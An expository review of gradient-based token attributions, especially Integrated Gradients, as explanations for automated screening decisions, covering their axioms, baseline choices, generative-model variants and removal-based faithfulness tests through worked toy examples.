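# Gradient-based token attributions as explanations for automated screening decisions: how faithful they are and what would make them acceptable

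## Screening decisions and the explanations offered for them

Automated screening is the use of a model's output to sort people for referral, refusal, investigation or further assessment. An employer may use it on covering letters, a lender on loan applications, and a clinic on transcripts of speech to look for signs of dementia. When the model's input is text, developers can explain the output with token attributions, which score each word, or piece of a word, for its contribution to that output. Software usually shows the scores by colouring the text. The coloured words may or may not be the reason for the decision, but readers tend to assume they are.

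krisenchat, a German crisis line, counsels people up to the age of 25 by text message. Thomas, Lucht and colleagues (2025), in *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence Text Classifier for Suicidality Prediction*, built and tested a classifier on 1,348 of its chat sessions. Three trained raters had sorted the sessions into three groups: no suicidal thoughts, suicidal ideation (a wish to be dead, or unspecific thoughts of suicide) and "advanced suicidal engagement", where the young person had considered a method, set a date, made preparations or attempted suicide. For a new session the model outputs a probability for each group.

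A service needs a threshold to turn a model's probabilities into screening decisions. Thomas and colleagues calculated how useful their model would be at different thresholds, between 0.15 and 0.30 for advanced engagement, but did not use it on live chats. At a threshold of 0.20, a service would refer a chat with a probability of 0.22 for urgent review and leave a chat with 0.18 in the ordinary queue. With a lower threshold, it would identify more young people in danger but also raise more false alarms. People choose the threshold, and an explanation based on the words in a chat cannot explain that choice.

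The explanations for the krisenchat model came from SHAP, a method that compares outputs across many combinations of words. Nguyen, Nur and colleagues (2023) provide a clearer example of gradient-based attribution and the coloured display. In *Conceptualizing Suicidal Behavior*, they trained a model to grade Reddit posts on four levels of suicide risk. They printed a sample post four times, coloured differently for each risk level. The post was written by ChatGPT, and its narrator is exhausted, feels alone in company and has thought about "ending it all". The total attribution was −4.08 for no risk, −1.80 for low, 7.77 for moderate and 3.48 for severe, and the model rated the post moderate. The same word can count towards one level and against another, so readers cannot interpret an attribution without knowing which output it belongs to. Nguyen and colleagues propose their method for preliminary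 screening, and expect such explanations to help mental health professionals understand and trust the predictions.

### What the model computes

A language model reads text in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. It represents every token by an embedding, a list of numbers (often several hundred) that it learned in training. From the embeddings the classifier computes one number per category, the logit, which can be anything from very negative to very positive. For a choice between two categories, a fixed formula turns the logit f into a probability:

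p = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

A logit of 0 gives a probability of 0.50, a logit of 2 gives 0.88, and a logit of −2 gives 0.12. With three or more categories, a similar formula makes the probabilities add up to one.

After training, the model's weights are fixed, so its output depends only on the text. The gradient is the rate at which the output changes as one number in a word's embedding changes. If raising one number by 0.01 raises the logit by 0.02, the gradient for that number is 2. The gradient describes only very small changes, so it may not predict the effect of deleting or replacing the word, which is a much larger change.

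A token with 768 numbers in its embedding has 768 gradients, which must be reduced to one score before the token can be shown in a single colour. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) describes several ways to do this. One method takes the overall size of the gradients, which shows how sensitive the output is to the token but not whether the token pushes it up or down. Another multiplies each gradient by the matching embedding number and adds up the products, which restores the sign. A third, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradients over a series of inputs between a reference text and the real one before multiplying.

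The choice of attribution method can greatly change how important a token appears. Bastings and colleagues applied four methods to the same model and the same sentence from a film review. The token "eastwood" got the highest score in the sentence from gradient size, a middling one from Integrated Gradients, and the lowest from both gradient times input and LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model to the outputs for altered copies of the text. A developer who suspected the model of relying on names could not tell whether this sentence supported or weakened that suspicion.

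### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gave the field its current distinction between plausibility and faithfulness. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the model's output. An explanation can have either without the other.

Suppose an employer trains a classifier on ten years of covering letters. Letters from one recruitment agency carry the line "Ref. B" at the foot, and the employer rejected nearly all of them. The model relies almost entirely on that line, giving letters with it a 0.9 probability of rejection and letters without it 0.1. One applicant's letter contains both the reference line and the sentence "I left my last job after three months". The attribution display colours "left" and "three months" deep red. The personnel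 officer finds this reasonable because she would have marked the same words. Yet deleting that sentence would leave the score at 0.9, while deleting the reference line would lower it to 0.1.

That highlight is plausible but unfaithful. A simple program could produce it by hiding reference lines before colouring the text, then stretching the tiny remaining scores to fill the colour scale. A faithful display would have shown "Ref. B" in red, and the officer would probably have reported it as a bug.

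Unfaithful explanations do harm when people act on the wrong reason. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that she believes reflects the model's reasoning. The worst case may be an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful. The harm can also be deliberate. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024), a survey of more than 110 explanation methods, cites experiments on recidivism, college admission and credit in which an unfaithful explanation could hide a model's reliance on race or gender.

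Jacovi and Goldberg argue that asking users whether explanations help cannot settle whether the explanations are faithful. People who could judge whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They describe a fictional display that colours random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would do better with this display than without it, because sensible-looking colours would accompany correct outputs, even though every colour would be false as an explanation. An explanation can therefore be useful without being at all faithful, though the example does not establish how often this happens. Some evidence suggests that users are less easily fooled than the example implies. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), people using an accurate classifier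 reported similar trust whether its explanations were random or closely matched to the model, but they followed its recommendations more often when the explanations matched.

If user opinion cannot measure faithfulness, researchers need another measure, and because nobody can inspect a model's "reasoning" directly, they rely on proxies. These proxies rest on different assumptions and can give different results from one task or model to the next. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes this and calls faithfulness an open validation problem. Every coloured text relies on one such assumption, that some parts of the input matter more than others and each part contributes independently. Jacovi and Goldberg call this the linearity assumption. In "I would never hurt myself", the effect of "hurt" plainly depends on "never", but colouring the two words separately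 cannot show that dependence.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that faithfulness should be judged by degree, for a particular model and task or for a particular region of inputs. Any explanation simpler than the model loses information, so a strict test will eventually find an input on which it fails, which makes a verdict of "not faithful" of little use. Their approach seems right for screening. An attribution method might be good enough for short loan applications and hopeless on two-hour crisis chats, so its faithfulness would have to be assessed separately for each.

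### Who is asking, and what

How faithful an explanation needs to be also depends on what someone means to do with it.

In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) list three aims for explaining a decision to the person it went against: to help her understand it, contest it, and learn what to change to get a different result. Their model explanation is a counterfactual, such as telling an applicant that she was refused a loan because her income was £30,000 and would have received it at £45,000. An attribution does not identify a change that would have altered the decision. A high score on "three months" does not show whether "six months" would have been enough.

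*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) distinguishes "recourse", information that helps someone obtain a different decision in future, from "contestability", information sufficient to demand that an institution revoke a past one. Telling a rejected applicant to get another internship offers recourse but gives them no grounds for saying that the refusal was wrong. Recourse hardly makes sense in some screening, such as checking chats for suicide risk, because it would teach a suicidal teenager which phrases keep a chat below the threshold. In such cases, the explanation owed to the person has to serve some other purpose.

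Affected people ask about much besides words and scores. In *Information That Matters* (Schmude, Koesten and colleagues, 2024), 24 people, including job-seekers, employment counsellors, retirees and care workers, questioned a researcher about one of two systems, either an algorithm for predicting job-seekers' chances of employment or a health wristband for older people. They asked what the system was for, who was responsible for it and whether the data were right. Those who saw high risks asked mainly about the intentions behind it.

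The clinician or caseworker has a different problem, which is deciding whether to trust this output about this person. A perfectly faithful attribution would show her which words influenced the model, but not whether they should have, and wrong outputs are displayed with coloured words just as right ones are. The model that Nguyen and colleagues chose for their displays picked the correct risk level for 63% of validation posts. If an attribution exposes a silly reason, she knows to discount the output. But attributions can also lead her to trust outputs she should question. *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (Alattal, Khoshravan Azar and colleagues, 2025) reports that explanations of individual cases raised clinicians' trust and their diagnostic accuracy overall, with over-reliance on the AI's suggestions as a safety concern. Her employer's interest may not match hers. In the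 hospital example in *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (2025), management wants clinicians to accept the system, while clinicians need to be able to question it. A plausible explanation helps management gain that acceptance whether or not it is faithful.

Developers want to know whether the model has learned a shortcut, which is a feature, such as "Ref. B", that predicts the label in the training data but is not a legitimate reason for the decision. Bastings and colleagues cite a real case in which sentiment classifiers trained on film reviews largely ignored the rest of a review when it contained a rating such as "3 out of 10". Plausibility is close to useless to developers because they most need to find the features that look wrong. They can also tolerate more noise than an applicant can, since they can look at thousands of texts and act on the pattern.

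A regulator has to look beyond a single text to determine whether the decision was lawful. Huang and Grote judge whether a model is justified by its use on everyone it affects, asking whether it is reliable, performs similarly across groups, and rests on legitimate considerations. They put the burden of showing reliability on developers and the institutions that use the model, whereas a person contesting a decision has to find the error herself. *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term* (2022) likewise describes auditors as needing aggregate comparisons of performance and a record of both machine and human decisions.

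An explanation can satisfy one of these people and fail the rest. The faithful version of the covering-letter display shows "Ref. B" in red. From this, the developer has found the shortcut she was looking for, and the personnel officer has good reason to set the output aside. The applicant has grounds for complaint, if anyone shows her the display and tells her what the reference means. The regulator still does not know whether the agency's candidates were mostly of one sex or ethnic group, which may decide the legal question and cannot be learned from the display for a single letter.

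### Why coloured words appeal

Text attributions are popular partly because they look like evidence. They highlight the person's own words, much as a lawyer or an examiner would underline a passage, and readers interpret the highlights as they would a person's underlining. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, describe this as a gap between what caused the model's decision and the human behaviour that readers attribute to the highlight. Readers may also misperceive the scores themselves. In the studies reported in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (2022), the length of a word and of its sentence altered how important lay readers judged the word to be.

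Participants in the fake-review study in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) often dismissed highlighted words as confusing or arbitrary and found explanations in sentences easier to follow. Their complaint was about plausibility, and fluent sentences can be as unfaithful as highlighted words.

Gradient methods also have practical advantages. Lyu and colleagues classify them as post-hoc, meaning that they work on a finished model without changing it, so a developer need not retrain the model or give up any accuracy. They also take little computation and need no new data or human labelling. A plain gradient takes one backward pass through the model, and the versions of Integrated Gradients that Bastings and colleagues tested took 100 or 1,000 gradient steps per text. However, gradient methods require access to the model's internals, so an employer that rents a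 classifier and sees only its outputs has to get the attributions from the vendor.

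## How Integrated Gradients gives each word a score

Integrated Gradients (IG) runs a model on the person's text and on a baseline, a reference input meant to carry no information. It then divides the difference between the two outputs among the tokens. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced the method in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, and one of their first examples was a screening model that graded diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. They suggested that specialists could use the scores to build trust in the grades and to decide borderline cases. They also applied IG to a model that sorts questions by type of answer, and found that the name "charles" counted towards classifying a question as yes/no.

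### From gradients to scores

The user first chooses which output to explain, and this can take some thought. *Behind the [MASK]* (Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde, 2026) applies IG to a dementia classifier that reads a transcript followed by the words "Patient has diagnosis" and a blank, then predicts the word in the blank. The output it explains is the model's probability of dementia, which comes from comparing the scores for "dementia", "alzheimer's", "disfluent" and "disordered" with the score for "healthy".

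The software then computes the gradient of the chosen output with respect to every number in every token's embedding. In a linear model, the output is a weighted sum of the inputs, so practitioners routinely multiply each weight by its input to see what contributed. Gradient times input applies the same method to neural networks, with the gradient in place of the weight. But a neural network's gradient varies from one input to another, and it may be close to zero for the text being explained.

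A toy model shows how this happens. Let x1 be 1 if a message contains the word "overdose" and 0 otherwise, and let x2 be the same for "goodbye". The output is F = min(1, x1 + x2), so either word alone gives the maximum output of 1. In a message with both words, x1 + x2 is 2. Lowering x1 from 1 to 0.99 reduces the sum to 1.99 but leaves the output at 1, so the gradient for x1 is 0. The gradient for x2 is 0 for the same reason. Gradient times input therefore scores both words 0, and a message with two warning words would appear with no colour.

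A model in this condition is saturated. Probabilities saturate more gradually than the toy model's output. At a probability of 0.50, a small increase in the logit raises the probability at a rate of 0.25 per unit, but at 0.99 the rate is about 0.01. The model's most confident outputs therefore tend to have the smallest gradients.

IG handles the flat region by averaging the gradients along a straight line from the baseline, here a message with neither word, to the actual input. Let α be the fraction of the distance covered. At α = 0.2, the input is (0.2, 0.2) and the output is 0.4. The output rises until α reaches 0.5, and the gradient up to that point is 1 for each word. After that, the output stays at 1 and both gradients are 0. The average gradient over the whole path is therefore 0.5 for each word. IG multiplies this average by the change in each input, which is 1, so each word scores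 0.5. The scores add up to 1, the difference between the outputs for the message and the baseline.

For an input x, a baseline x′ and a model F, the score of the i-th number in the input is:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x_i] dα

Computers replace the integral with a sum over m evenly spaced points:

IG_i ≈ (x_i − x′_i) × (1/m) × Σ ∂F(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)) / ∂x_i, for k = 1 to m

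With m = 5 in the toy model, the gradient is 1 at the first two points and 0 at the other three. Each word gets 0.4, so the total is 0.8, which is a fifth too low. With m = 25, each word gets 0.48 and the total is 0.96. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the total within 5% of the correct figure, though a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. They advise users to always compare the total with the difference in outputs and to add steps if the two do not match.

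In a real language model, each x_i is one number in one token's embedding. Software adds up the scores for each token, or combines them in some other way, and usually merges the pieces of a word too. *Interpreto* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025), a software library for explaining language models, scores whole words by default because pieces of words and special symbols can be hard to interpret. A word's score also depends on how its pieces are merged. If a model splits "overdosed" into three pieces with scores of 0.3, 0.4 and −0.1, adding them gives 0.6 and averaging gives 0.2, but only adding keeps the total for the text correct.

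### What the axioms guarantee

Sundararajan and colleagues defended IG by listing properties that any attribution method ought to have, which they called axioms, and proving that IG has them. They decided against experiments, such as blanking out the highest-scoring pixels of an image and measuring the fall in the output, because they could not interpret the results. A surprising result might be due to the attribution method, an odd model, or the unnatural image left after the blanking.

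| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity | If the input and the baseline differ in one feature and have different outputs, that feature gets a score other than zero. A feature on which the output never depends gets zero. |
| Implementation invariance | Two models with the same output for every possible input get the same scores, however their developers built them. |
| Completeness | The scores add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. |
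| Linearity | If one model is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs. |
| Symmetry | If swapping two features never changes the output, and the two have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they get equal scores. |

Plain gradients violate the sensitivity axiom, as the toy model shows. Two rival methods, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, pass scores backwards through the network layer by layer and violate implementation invariance.

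Sundararajan and colleagues also claimed that only path methods, which accumulate gradients along a route from the baseline to the input, satisfy all of implementation invariance, completeness, linearity and the second half of sensitivity. They further claimed that IG, which follows a straight line, is the only path method that satisfies symmetry. They took the first claim from the economics of cost sharing, where users of a service have to divide its cost. IG corresponds to a cost-sharing rule that Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley published in 1974.

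The first part of the claim is false as stated. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, point out that the theorem from economics assumes costs never fall when someone demands more of the service. Classifiers don't meet a similar condition, because an extra word can easily lower the output. As a counterexample, they give a method whose path overshoots and doubles back. It satisfies all the axioms in the claim, yet it can give a negative score to a feature that never lowers the output. They restore the result by adding an axiom called non-decreasing positivity, under which no feature may get a negative score if moving any feature from its baseline value towards its actual value never lowers the output. Even then, IG is only one of the methods that qualify, which include every average of paths that never double back.

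The symmetry argument also has a gap. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, explain that symmetry restricts a path only where two features have equal values in the input and in the baseline. A method can use a straight path in those cases and a curved one in all others. They add affine scale invariance to single out IG among methods whose paths never double back. This axiom requires the scores to stay the same when an input's units change, for example from Fahrenheit to Celsius. They also prove that several other sets of axioms characterize IG, but conclude that a single best attribution method is unlikely to exist.

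A vendor therefore cannot claim that IG is the only mathematically acceptable choice. The best-known alternative, the Shapley value behind SHAP, switches features from their baseline values to their actual ones in every possible order and averages the effects. Sundararajan and colleagues compare the two on the function min(x1, x2), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). IG gives the whole output of 1 to x1, because x1 is the smaller number all along the path from baseline to input, while the Shapley value gives each feature half. They admit that preferring either answer seems somewhat subjective. Their practical case for IG is partly that it takes less computation, since the number of orderings in the Shapley calculation grows very quickly with the number of features.

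### Why the axioms do not establish faithfulness

The axioms ensure that the scores add up and that similar features get similar treatment, but scores can satisfy them without explaining how the model works. Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that completeness is a theorem about the method, not a hypothesis about any dataset or model. It holds equally for a good classifier, one that relies on a shortcut and one with random weights, so checking that the scores add up only tests whether they were calculated correctly.

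Very different models can also produce the same entries. Each model below gives an output of 1 to a message with both warning words and 0 to a message with neither:

| Model | Formula | Output after deleting one word | IG scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either word is enough | min(1, x1 + x2) | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Both words are necessary | max(0, x1 + x2 − 1) | 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Each word adds half | (x1 + x2) / 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

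A young person who asked whether "goodbye" made the difference should get a different answer in each of the three cases, but the coloured display would be the same in all of them. IG divides a total among the words, as its definition requires. Sundararajan and colleagues state that their method does not address interactions between features or the logic of the network.

The reverse can also happen. The models min(1, x1 + x2) and min(1, x1 + 3·x2) agree on every possible message, because each word is either present or absent, which leaves only four cases. But on the straight path, the second model reaches its maximum at α = 0.25, and until then its gradient for x2 is three times its gradient for x1. IG therefore gives 0.25 to "overdose" and 0.75 to "goodbye". This does not violate implementation invariance, because the models differ at inputs such as (0.2, 0.2), although no real message can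 contain a fifth of each word. A third model, max(x1, x2), also agrees with the other two on every possible message. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn use this function to show that IG can be undefined, because the whole path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) lies on the line x1 = x2, where the gradient does not exist.

The scores therefore depend partly on the model's outputs for inputs that lie between real texts, which occur neither in training nor in actual decisions. The scores may also be unstable. None of the axioms requires similar inputs to get similar scores, and Lundstrom and colleagues prove that for networks with sharp corners, as many networks have, there may be no limit to how fast IG scores change as the input changes.

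Sarpong and Commey warn too against reading attributions as causal effects, which requires assumptions that users seldom state and that seldom hold.

### The choices behind a score

Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method depends on assumptions, and they want researchers to report those assumptions along with the scores. Anyone who applies IG to text has to choose at least a baseline, an output, a way of reducing each embedding to one number, and a path.

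The baseline is the hardest of these to get right. For images, Sundararajan and colleagues use a black picture. For text, they recommend an embedding of all zeros. They concede that this corresponds to no valid input, but argue that unimportant words tend to get small embeddings in training, so zero roughly represents an unimportant word. Other users prefer a symbol from the model's vocabulary. The padding symbol fills short texts out to a standard length, and since models normally ignore it, its embedding may mean very little. The mask symbol marks a hidden word. It appears constantly in the training of models such as BERT, but it is scattered among real words and never makes up an entire text. The unknown-word symbol stands for anything outside the vocabulary, and a model may have learned to associate it with misspellings or foreign names.

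Most generative models have no symbol for missing information. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that any "blank" input is therefore unlike what these models saw in training, so a change in output may reflect how the model responds to unfamiliar input rather than the role of the missing word. The paper proposes training the model from the beginning on texts with hidden tokens, so that it learns to treat a mask as missing information. This is possible for a developer building a new model, but not for a clinic that has bought an existing one.

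A poorly chosen baseline can reverse the explanation. Suppose a crisis service refers any chat to which its model gives a probability of 0.20 or more. One chat gets 0.22, but the blank baseline gets 0.30. The word scores must add up to the difference, −0.08, so on balance the display shows the young person's words as reasons against referral, even though the service will refer the chat. Sundararajan and colleagues advise users to check that the output at the baseline is near zero, which would prevent this. Users can also average the scores over many baselines, such as texts from the training data. The scores then add up to the difference between the chat's output and the average baseline output, so they show how each word contributed to making this chat's result differ from a typical one.

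Because Integrated Gradients multiplies by (x_i − x′_i), anything identical to the baseline gets a score of zero, whatever its role. Lundstrom and colleagues mention this problem for a blackbird in an image compared with a black baseline. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) describes a related case, in which the output is flat along the whole path, so every score is zero. Completeness still holds because the output never changes. Whether this is a failure depends on the question being asked. The zeros correctly reflect that the text and the baseline produce the same output, but they don't explain why the model rated the text so low.

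The choice between logit and probability can change the ranking of the words. Suppose a two-way classifier has a logit of −2 at the baseline and 4 at the text. The word scores add up to 6 for the logit and 0.86 for the probability. The probability scores come mostly from the middle of the path, where the probability rises fastest. A word that affects the output only near the end of the path, when the model is already confident, may therefore rank high by logit and low by probability. With three or more categories, a word can also raise the probability of "severe" merely by lowering the logit for "moderate", which is why Poché and colleagues made logits the default in their library. However, decisions depend on probabilities and thresholds, so a user who wants to explain a referral has some reason to explain the probability, as Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde did.

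The reduction from an embedding to a single number can change the ranking more visibly. Suppose embeddings had only three numbers, and IG gave these scores for two words:

| Word | Scores for the three numbers | Sum | Mean | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "alone" | 0.6, −0.5, 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.07 | 0.79 |
| "pills" | 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.13 | 0.24 |

The sum equals the dot product of the averaged gradient and the difference between the word's embedding and the baseline's. It keeps the sign and preserves completeness. The mean divides every sum by the same number, so it keeps the ranking but shrinks the total. The norm, the square root of the sum of squares, measures the overall size of the values and ignores their signs. "Pills" matters twice as much as "alone" by the sum, but less than a third as much by the norm. Some researchers mix the approaches. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026)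 uses signed sums as scores but compares text and images using only the scores' absolute values. Experiments with planted shortcuts have measured how much the choice of reduction and baseline matters in practice.

### A path through real words

A point on the straight path, such as the one halfway between the embeddings of "good" and the padding symbol, may not be near any word, and the model has never processed anything like it. *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (Sanyal and Ren, 2021) uses a path that stays closer to the vocabulary. The algorithm starts from the actual word and searches its nearest neighbours for a suitable next word. It then adjusts that word's embedding so that every number moves towards the baseline, which keeps the method within the family of path methods. It repeats these steps until it reaches the baseline.

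They tested two versions of the new method on three language models and three sets of film reviews. To compare them with IG and other gradient methods, they removed or kept the top 20% of words and measured the change in output. The new method did better in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset. For DistilBERT, a small model, on the IMDB reviews, removing the top words chosen by the better version lowered the model's confidence by 0.32, compared with 0.18 for ordinary IG. Ordinary IG did better only for RoBERTa on the same reviews.

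Sanyal and Ren's results only weakly support their explanation that paths closer to real words produce better scores. Across the nine combinations, the average correlation between closeness and score was only 0.32, and for RoBERTa on IMDB it was −0.68. On the IMDB reviews with DistilBERT, a version that picked its next word at random from the entire vocabulary still achieved about nine-tenths of their method's improvement over IG, measured by the change in log-probability. A path can also pass close to a real word at every position and still represent a nonsensical sentence, and Sanyal and Ren acknowledge that they did not strongly enforce meaning.

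Sanyal and Ren's method also complicates the check that the word scores add up to the correct total. Adding steps brings ordinary IG's total closer to the correct figure, but it lengthens the new method's path and increases the error, so users have to insert extra points between existing ones. Doing this three times cut the error from 4.9% to 1.9% in one test, but made the removal score slightly worse. Sanyal and Ren also asked people to rank explanations of 50 sentences from each of two datasets, and their method ranked significantly better than IG. Since the raters saw only the highlighted sentence and the predicted label, the ranking measures plausibility.

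Researchers disagree about whether integrating along a path improves attributions for large language models. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026), which used a zero baseline and the norm, reports that integration made the attributions worse and took much more computation. *GrAInS* (2025) reports that IG was the most reliable of the gradient methods it compared on language models and vision-language models. Neither finding settles the question, because the two papers used different set-ups and "IG" can refer to different versions of the method.

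### When a generative model does the screening

An employer may skip the classifier and give each covering letter to a general language model, with an instruction such as "Should we interview this applicant? Answer yes or no." The model writes its answer one token at a time. Walker and Ewetz (2025) observe in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* that each step is itself a classification, with the whole vocabulary as the categories. IG can therefore explain the logit of "no" as it would explain a classifier's output. The logit of "no" minus the logit of "yes" may be a more useful target, since a word in the letter might raise both logits equally and leave the answer unchanged. By the linearity axiom, each word's score for this difference is its score for "no" minus its score for "yes".

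The input now includes the employer's instructions, so the total is divided among their words and the applicant's. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde had fixed wording around their transcripts and left those tokens out of the scores they reported. The remaining scores then no longer add up to the difference in outputs, and a reader cannot tell how much the fixed wording contributed. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* instead uses a baseline that keeps the fixed wording and blanks only the user's material. Each word in the fixed wording then gets a score of exactly zero, and the other scores add up to the difference the user's material made to the output.

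This second arrangement suits screening better, as long as someone reports the output at the baseline. Suppose "no" leads "yes" by 3.0 with the letter and by 2.5 with a blank input instead. The applicant's words then account for only 0.5 of the lead, and the other 2.5 is there before the model reads any of them. A display that stretches 0.5 to fill the colour scale would hide this, which is the most important fact about the decision.

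Every token in a longer answer has its own set of scores, which raises the question of how to combine them. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) proposes a gradient method for this setting, Grad-ELLM. Unlike Integrated Gradients, it uses no baseline or path. Language models pass information between tokens by attention, in which each token's representation takes in a weighted mixture of vectors from the tokens before it. At each generation step and in each selected layer, Grad-ELLM takes the gradient of the next token's logit with respect to that mixture, which measures how sensitive the logit is to each number in the mixture. For each earlier token, it multiplies these gradients by the token's vector and by a measure of how strongly attention favours that token, then adds up the products and sets any negative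 total to zero. It then combines the layers and rescales the results.

Huang and Chan tested Grad-ELLM on five datasets with a Llama and a Mistral model. In one test, which blanks token embeddings at random, the higher a token's score, the more likely its embedding is to be blanked. Grad-ELLM had the best average on this test for both models. For one model it scored 0.92, against 0.86 for IG and 0.78 for random scores. For the other it scored 0.52, against 0.50 for both IG and random scores. The larger lead depends on a single dataset of yes/no questions. Averaged over the other four datasets, Grad-ELLM scored 0.55 and simple attention weights scored 0.57. In the complementary test, which keeps the highly scored tokens, IG was slightly ahead of Grad-ELLM for both models. Grad-ELLM also discards every negative contribution, so it is poorly suited to showing reasons on both sides of a decision.

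Walker and Ewetz address the case where a model writes out some reasoning before its verdict. Existing methods score the prompt's direct influence on each generated token and add up the scores, ignoring the influence of earlier generated tokens on later ones. Suppose a model reads a covering letter, writes "The applicant may not stay long", and then writes "Reject". The model's own sentence contributes 0.6 of the influence on "Reject", "I left my last job after three months" contributes 0.1, and "I do not drive" contributes 0.3. The short job contributes 0.8 of the influence on the model's own sentence, and not driving contributes 0.2. If we count only direct influence on "Reject", not driving matters three times as much as the short job.

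The CAGE method arranges these influences in a graph and follows them back to the prompt. The short job gets its direct 0.1 plus 0.6 × 0.8, or 0.58, and now scores higher than not driving, which gets 0.3 plus 0.6 × 0.2, or 0.42. For a long answer, CAGE puts all the influences in a matrix A and adds up the influence along every route at once as A(I − A)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix. Any attribution method, including IG, can supply the initial scores. If the answer is a single token, there are no intermediate steps, so CAGE gives the same result as ordinary attribution.

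Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE with four language models. They removed sentences from the prompt in order of score and tracked the probability of the original answer. CAGE beat simple addition in all 80 main comparisons, though the gains were sometimes small with IG as the starting method. They also used arithmetic problems padded with irrelevant sentences and measured how many of the necessary sentences got a fair share of the score. On these problems, CAGE with IG did better than simple addition for two models (0.64 against 0.55 for the best) and slightly worse for the other two. CAGE's largest improvements came with methods that replace parts of the text and observe the effect.

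In its graph, CAGE sets negative influences to zero and rescales the rest so that those on each generated token add up to 1. Walker and Ewetz explain that negative values would cancel out or oscillate as they passed through the graph, and report that dropping either rule made the results worse. But both rules hide information that matters in screening. If an applicant's "I stayed nine years in the job before that" counted against rejection, it disappears from the explanation. And because the shares always add up to 1, they don't show whether the letter changed the model's output a lot or hardly at all.

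## Tests that remove the highlighted words

Researchers usually test whether the highlighted words mattered to the model, which axioms cannot show, by removing them. They delete or hide the tokens with the highest scores, run the model again and measure how much its output changes. If the explanation is faithful, the output should change more than it would if they removed the same number of random tokens.

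### What the tests measure

*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) defined two such measures for text. The benchmark has seven datasets in which people marked the passages that support each label. Let p(x) be the model's probability for the category it chose on the full text x, and let r be the highlighted tokens.

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r alone)

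High comprehensiveness is good because it means the model's confidence fell when the highlighted words were removed. Low sufficiency is good because it means the model was about as confident with only the highlighted words as with the full text. Some papers reverse the sign of sufficiency so that higher is better on both measures. The comprehensiveness and sufficiency figures below follow the two formulas above.

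In the covering-letter example, the model gives a 0.9 probability of rejection to letters with the line "Ref. B" and 0.1 to letters without it. Suppose the line on its own also gets 0.9. Highlighting "Ref. B" then gets a comprehensiveness of 0.8 and a sufficiency of 0, both good scores. Highlighting "I left my last job after three months" gets 0 and 0.8, both bad scores, so it fails the test even though the personnel officer would have accepted it.

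Attribution methods score every token, so the tester has to decide how many of them count as highlighted. DeYoung and colleagues averaged over several cut-offs, taking the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. Deletion and insertion use the whole ranking instead. In deletion, the tester starts with the full text and removes tokens in order, highest score first. In insertion, the tester starts with a blank text and restores tokens in the same order. If r_k is the set of tokens removed or restored by step k, and there are K steps:

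deletion = (1/K) × Σ p(x without r_k)

insertion = (1/K) × Σ p(r_k alone)

A good ranking gives a low deletion score, since the probability falls early, and a high insertion score, since it rises early. The deletion and insertion tests are nearly the same as comprehensiveness and sufficiency. With the same cut-offs and the same way of removing words, average comprehensiveness is p(x) minus the deletion score, and average sufficiency is p(x) minus the insertion score.

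These numbers mean little without a comparison, because some models become less confident whichever words are removed. DeYoung and colleagues therefore also scored random highlights. On film reviews, comprehensiveness was 0.06 for random highlights, 0.14 for plain gradients and 0.19 for LIME. On a fact-checking dataset, it was 0.03 for random highlights and only 0.06 for plain gradients. DeYoung and colleagues did not test Integrated Gradients.

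Plausibility and faithfulness also diverged on the film reviews. Attention weights agreed best with the passages people had marked, followed by plain gradients and then LIME, but the three methods ranked in the opposite order on comprehensiveness.

### Words that can stand in for each other

The tests have trouble with repetition, as the toy models with the words "overdose" and "goodbye" show. Integrated Gradients gives both words 0.5 in all three models below, but the removal scores differ:

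| Model | Comprehensiveness of one word | Sufficiency of one word | Comprehensiveness of both | Sufficiency of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either word is enough | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Both words are necessary | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Each word adds half | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

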